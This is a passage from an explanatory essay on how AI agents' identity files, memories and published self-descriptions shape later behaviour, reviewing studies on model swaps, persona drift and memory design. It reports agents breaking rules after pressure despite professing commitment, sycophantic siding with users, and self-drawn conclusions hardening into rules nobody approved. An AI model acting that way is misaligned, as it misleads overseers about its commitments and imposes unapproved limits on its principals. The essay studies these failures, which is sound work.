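Salamon and Rayhawk make the opposite case about people in *Cached Selves*. They argue that people build a self-image from whatever they remember saying and doing, including things they said to please a friend or because a salesperson tricked them, and then get stuck with it. Their possible remedies include going back to the raw data instead of trusting old conclusions, and avoiding claims that would be embarrassing to retract. They also suggest trying to ignore "sunk words" the way people try to ignore sunk costs, which are money already spent that shouldn't affect the next decision.

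The essay relies partly on the foot-in-the-door experiments, but later research found that the effect is small on average. In a note added in 2021, one of its two writers said that most of the related priming studies had probably failed to replicate. The strategies still seemed useful to that writer, who advised readers not to treat those studies as a reason to believe in them.

An agent may have more reason than a person to worry about its self-descriptions. Tallam points out that people can describe themselves differently without changing, but an agent that loads a description into every session may change as soon as someone edits it. The description then has what Tallam calls "constitutional force". For example, "I always ask before deleting files" began as a generous summary of what happened on Monday, but in the identity file it would work as a rule that nobody at the firm had decided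 to adopt.

Protecting such a sentence would make matters worse. Lam and colleagues warn that strict checks could cause "knowledge ossification", in which an agent rejects, for example, a user's new address because it conflicts with the old one. A gate that protected the firm's deletion rule would reject a later note that backed-up folders no longer need approval.

The two arguments apply best to different kinds of statement. A limit the manager has approved is worth protecting even if it is sometimes inconvenient, but a conclusion the agent drew about itself from a few events deserves much less protection because nobody has checked it.

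### The same files with a different model

Operators often replace an agent's model with a newer or cheaper one and expect the agent's files to preserve its character. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They wrote an identity file for an office assistant with four principles, including "Pressure is a signal, not a command", and a memory of three occasions when the assistant had refused to cut corners. They loaded the same files into three open-weight models and gave each model 96 workplace decisions from 12 regulated fields, five times each.

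Each model first described how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an option in a specific scenario and received a message challenging its choice. A separate model rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

Every model professed a strong commitment in every run, with average ratings of at least 4.9. After the challenge, the models still broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. The last two columns show how much the files changed the share of runs that followed the rules, and how much an added instruction changed it further.

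| Model | Broke the rules (%) | Effect of the files (points) | Effect of the added instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.2 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.9 | +5.8 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.5 | +1.2 | −0.6 |

Only Gemma clearly benefited from the files. The gain was largest, at 10 points, when someone argued that a rule didn't apply. Kang and colleagues suggest that the memories of resisting pressure may explain this, but they didn't test the memories separately from the principles.

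The added instruction told the model that its infrastructure had changed but its identity had not, and to "re-anchor" to its documented identity if it noticed any drift. The instruction had no statistically significant effects. A new model may be unable to follow such an instruction because it has never behaved as the old model did, so it has nothing to compare itself with.

Sharing the files didn't make the models more alike either. The models followed the rules in about 91 to 94% of runs without the files and about 94 to 97% with them, so the gap between the best and worst model stayed at around three points. Gemma moved from last place to first.

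The test left little room for improvement, since the models usually followed the rules anyway and were shown them in every condition. The models' stated commitments were also uninformative, because they were equally strong without the files. The researchers had written the memories, so no model was being held to a decision it had made itself.

An identity file may also fail to bind an agent for other reasons. Perrier and Bennett (2026) note in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that an agent can effectively ignore identity text in its context, because that text competes with everything else there. Rewording a limit can also lead the model to treat it as a different limit.

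Wording may affect the hold of past statements to some extent. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) recommends personas that name actions, such as "prioritize reading documents", over ones that name dispositions, such as "be thorough". By the same reasoning, "I ask the manager before deleting a shared folder" should carry over to new tasks better than "I am careful". But the paper also reports that the story around a task can affect an agent's behavior more than its persona does, and that even explicit orders about how often to take an action didn't cancel the story's effect.

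### Restoring an old self-description

Editing a statement may not remove its influence if the agent has already saved other notes. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini by replacing the agent's initial description, which stressed caution and uncertainty, with one that stressed quick, decisive answers. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and chose which of these interactions to save. Finally, Tallam restored the cautious description but kept the agent's memory.

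A judge model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The average was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the new description and the memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was:

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

So about two thirds of the change survived. But the saved notes recorded users asking for speed, so reading them might also have made an agent that had been cautious from the start more decisive. Tallam didn't test such an agent. The experiment suggests that the notes outweighed the restored description, but it doesn't show that the deleted description had any lasting influence.

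A second experiment used two models and compared the text of their answers without a judge. By a measure of meaning, the answers after the restoration still differed from the originals by 78 to 80% as much, on average, as the answers before it. But this time the memory was a fixed list of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, so nothing in it came from the period when the agent had the decisive description. Any extra text might have changed the answers as much. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish a lasting effect from a general effect of changing the context.

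### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

An agent can avoid storing conclusions instead of correcting them later. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested a design that keeps a full record of each task and its outcome but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and either uses them directly or has the model turn them into temporary guidance, such as steps to copy, a general plan or mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for extra calls to the model. After the task, it saves the new record and discards the guidance.

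The researchers tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, agents with this design succeeded at 59.9% of new tasks on average. Agents that kept and reused only records averaged 53.5%, those that reused only stored rules averaged 49.0%, and those that reused both averaged 49.3%.

Those designs differed in several ways, so a narrower comparison is more informative. In four settings, the researchers let agents write guidance as usual and varied only whether the agents kept it for later tasks. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed.

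| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the guidance helped in all four settings, though much more for Llama than for Qwen. Each figure is an average of three runs. Discarding guidance is the only one of the three loosening approaches described here that has been tested on text agents wrote themselves, but that text was about how to do tasks, not about the agents' own character.

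An agent can still return to old conclusions indirectly. If bad guidance leads it to take a wrong step, the record of that step remains, and the agent may later draw the same bad conclusion from that record. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found patterns consistent with it but didn't establish that the earlier guidance caused the later errors.

With this design, the firm's agent would keep Monday's log, including the fact that the folder held the only copy of a lease. On Thursday, it would decide afresh whether to ask, and could take the new hourly backups into account. It could still publish "I always ask before deleting files", but it would have to avoid rereading the post, because the post is a stored conclusion. The drawback is that readers could no longer treat the post as a promise. A milder remedy is to give the agent better instructions for writing lessons,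 like those Nakayashiki tested, so that it keeps its conclusions but they are less likely to be wrong.

### Asking a copy that hasn't seen the post

An agent could also find out what it would have decided without its old post. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this idea on other sources of bias. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender, and measured how much that information changed the log-odds of a Yes.

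Knowing the applicant's race and gender moved the models' answers by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, compared with their answers when they had never seen those details. Asking the models to answer as if they didn't know the details increased the gaps to 5.46 and 9.24. When the models were given a version of the case without the details but the original stayed in the context, the gaps were still 3.81 and 7.25.

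The researchers then showed the models the answer of a fresh copy that had received only the edited case. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. This brought their decisions closer to the uninformed ones than any of the instructions had, and the decisions no longer significantly favored any group.

The method worked less well against sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The researchers gave both models 60 disputes and varied which side the user called "mine". Qwen leaned toward the user's side in every dispute. GPT-4.1 did so on average but leaned the other way in a minority of disputes. Seeing a copy's answer reduced this bias but didn't remove it, partly because the models were more likely to overrule the copy when it didn't favor the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. The models also rarely consulted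 a copy on their own in these disputes, so an operator would probably need to build the step into the agent's program.

Neither test involved a model's own earlier statements. If the results also apply to those, telling an agent to disregard an old post that is still in its context may do little good or even backfire. The program could instead send Thursday's request and the facts about the backups to a fresh copy, without the post. If the copy would clear the disk and the agent would wait, the post may explain the difference. Someone would still have to decide what to leave out, since a copy that never learned about the lease might make a worse decision.

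### Telling a model to separate pressure from evidence

A more selective instruction might tell a model to resist pressure but respond to new facts. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) tested such instructions on three small open-weight models in 12 scenarios. In one scenario, a review panel considered whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence was a new laboratory result showing a bacterial infection, and the pressure was a clinic director asking for a prescription before a holiday. The researchers varied the evidence and the pressure independently.

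One instruction told the models not to change their judgment "merely because a stakeholder expresses authority", urgency or a preferred conclusion. With it, Gemma 3 12B shifted toward the director's preferred answer by 9.0 points less on a 100-point probability scale. But counting shifts in either direction, pressure changed Gemma's answers by 6.7 points more than before. Some answers now moved away from what the director wanted, so the instruction partly replaced compliance with opposition.

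A combined instruction also told the models to update when relevant new facts justified it. Under pressure, the instruction increased Gemma's response to evidence by 23.5 points. The estimates for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were also positive, at 9.9 and 17.8 points, but too uncertain to show that it had helped.

The pressure in these scenarios came from other people, not from anything the model had said. An operator might adapt the combined instruction to read, "Don't follow a rule just because you published it, but do follow it if the reasons for it still apply." Leaving out the second half could make an agent break good rules just to show that it isn't bound by them, though nobody has tested either version.

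Researchers with access to a model's weights can also intervene inside the model, as Armstrong did by removing the commitment direction, though this can change unrelated answers too.

### What an agent could change about its posts

Four publishing habits might make an agent's record useful without giving old statements too much influence: dating claims, linking to evidence, making corrections visible, and recording acts separately from any statement of character. All four are still proposals for published posts, although researchers have tested related methods on other kinds of records.

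Dating a claim would help an agent recognize that it might be out of date. Lam and colleagues propose giving stored notes less weight as they age, using a formula from earlier research:

$$w = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *t* is the time since the agent last retrieved the note, and η and κ set how quickly the weight falls. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, a note last retrieved 30 days ago has a weight of 0.37, and one retrieved yesterday has a weight of 0.97. This creates a problem for self-descriptions, because a post that the agent rereads every morning would keep nearly its full weight, however old it was. For a claim such as "I always ask before deleting files", it would make more sense to measure *t* from the last time someone checked the claim against the log.

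A link to evidence lets a reader, or the agent itself, check a published account. In the closest test, Cerruti and colleagues rebuilt permission records from the original messages, which greatly reduced unauthorized actions. Lam and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for memory in general, with an unchangeable log of raw observations beside the editable notes. They reason that if each update adds an error of at most ε, then *T* updates could add up to *T*ε, but correcting the notes against the log every *N* updates would limit the buildup to about *N*ε. With 1,000 updates and a correction every 20, the limit would be 50 times lower. This assumes that the corrections work and that the log is accurate. A link also doesn't help an agent that loads the post without opening the log.

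Visible corrections have some indirect support, since correcting a memory store early protected it better than correcting it later in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A search could return the original post without a correction published separately, so it would be safer to put the correction at the top of the original. Salamon and Rayhawk suggest telling people in advance that one often changes one's mind. An agent could write, "I currently ask before deleting files, and I'll update this post if that changes."

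Recording an agent's acts separately from descriptions of its character would keep one event from turning into a trait. Salamon and Rayhawk recommend something similar for people, who might say "I have a pattern of forgetting library due dates" instead of calling themselves disorganized. The firm's agent could keep a dated log that it can add to but not edit, with entries such as "Asked the manager before clearing the project folder." A short statement of its standards would go in a separate file that changes only with the manager's approval. The manager could then protect the standards without also protecting the agent's conclusions about itself. The agent's private notes need the same separation, or an old self-description could survive there after the manager has removed it from the file.
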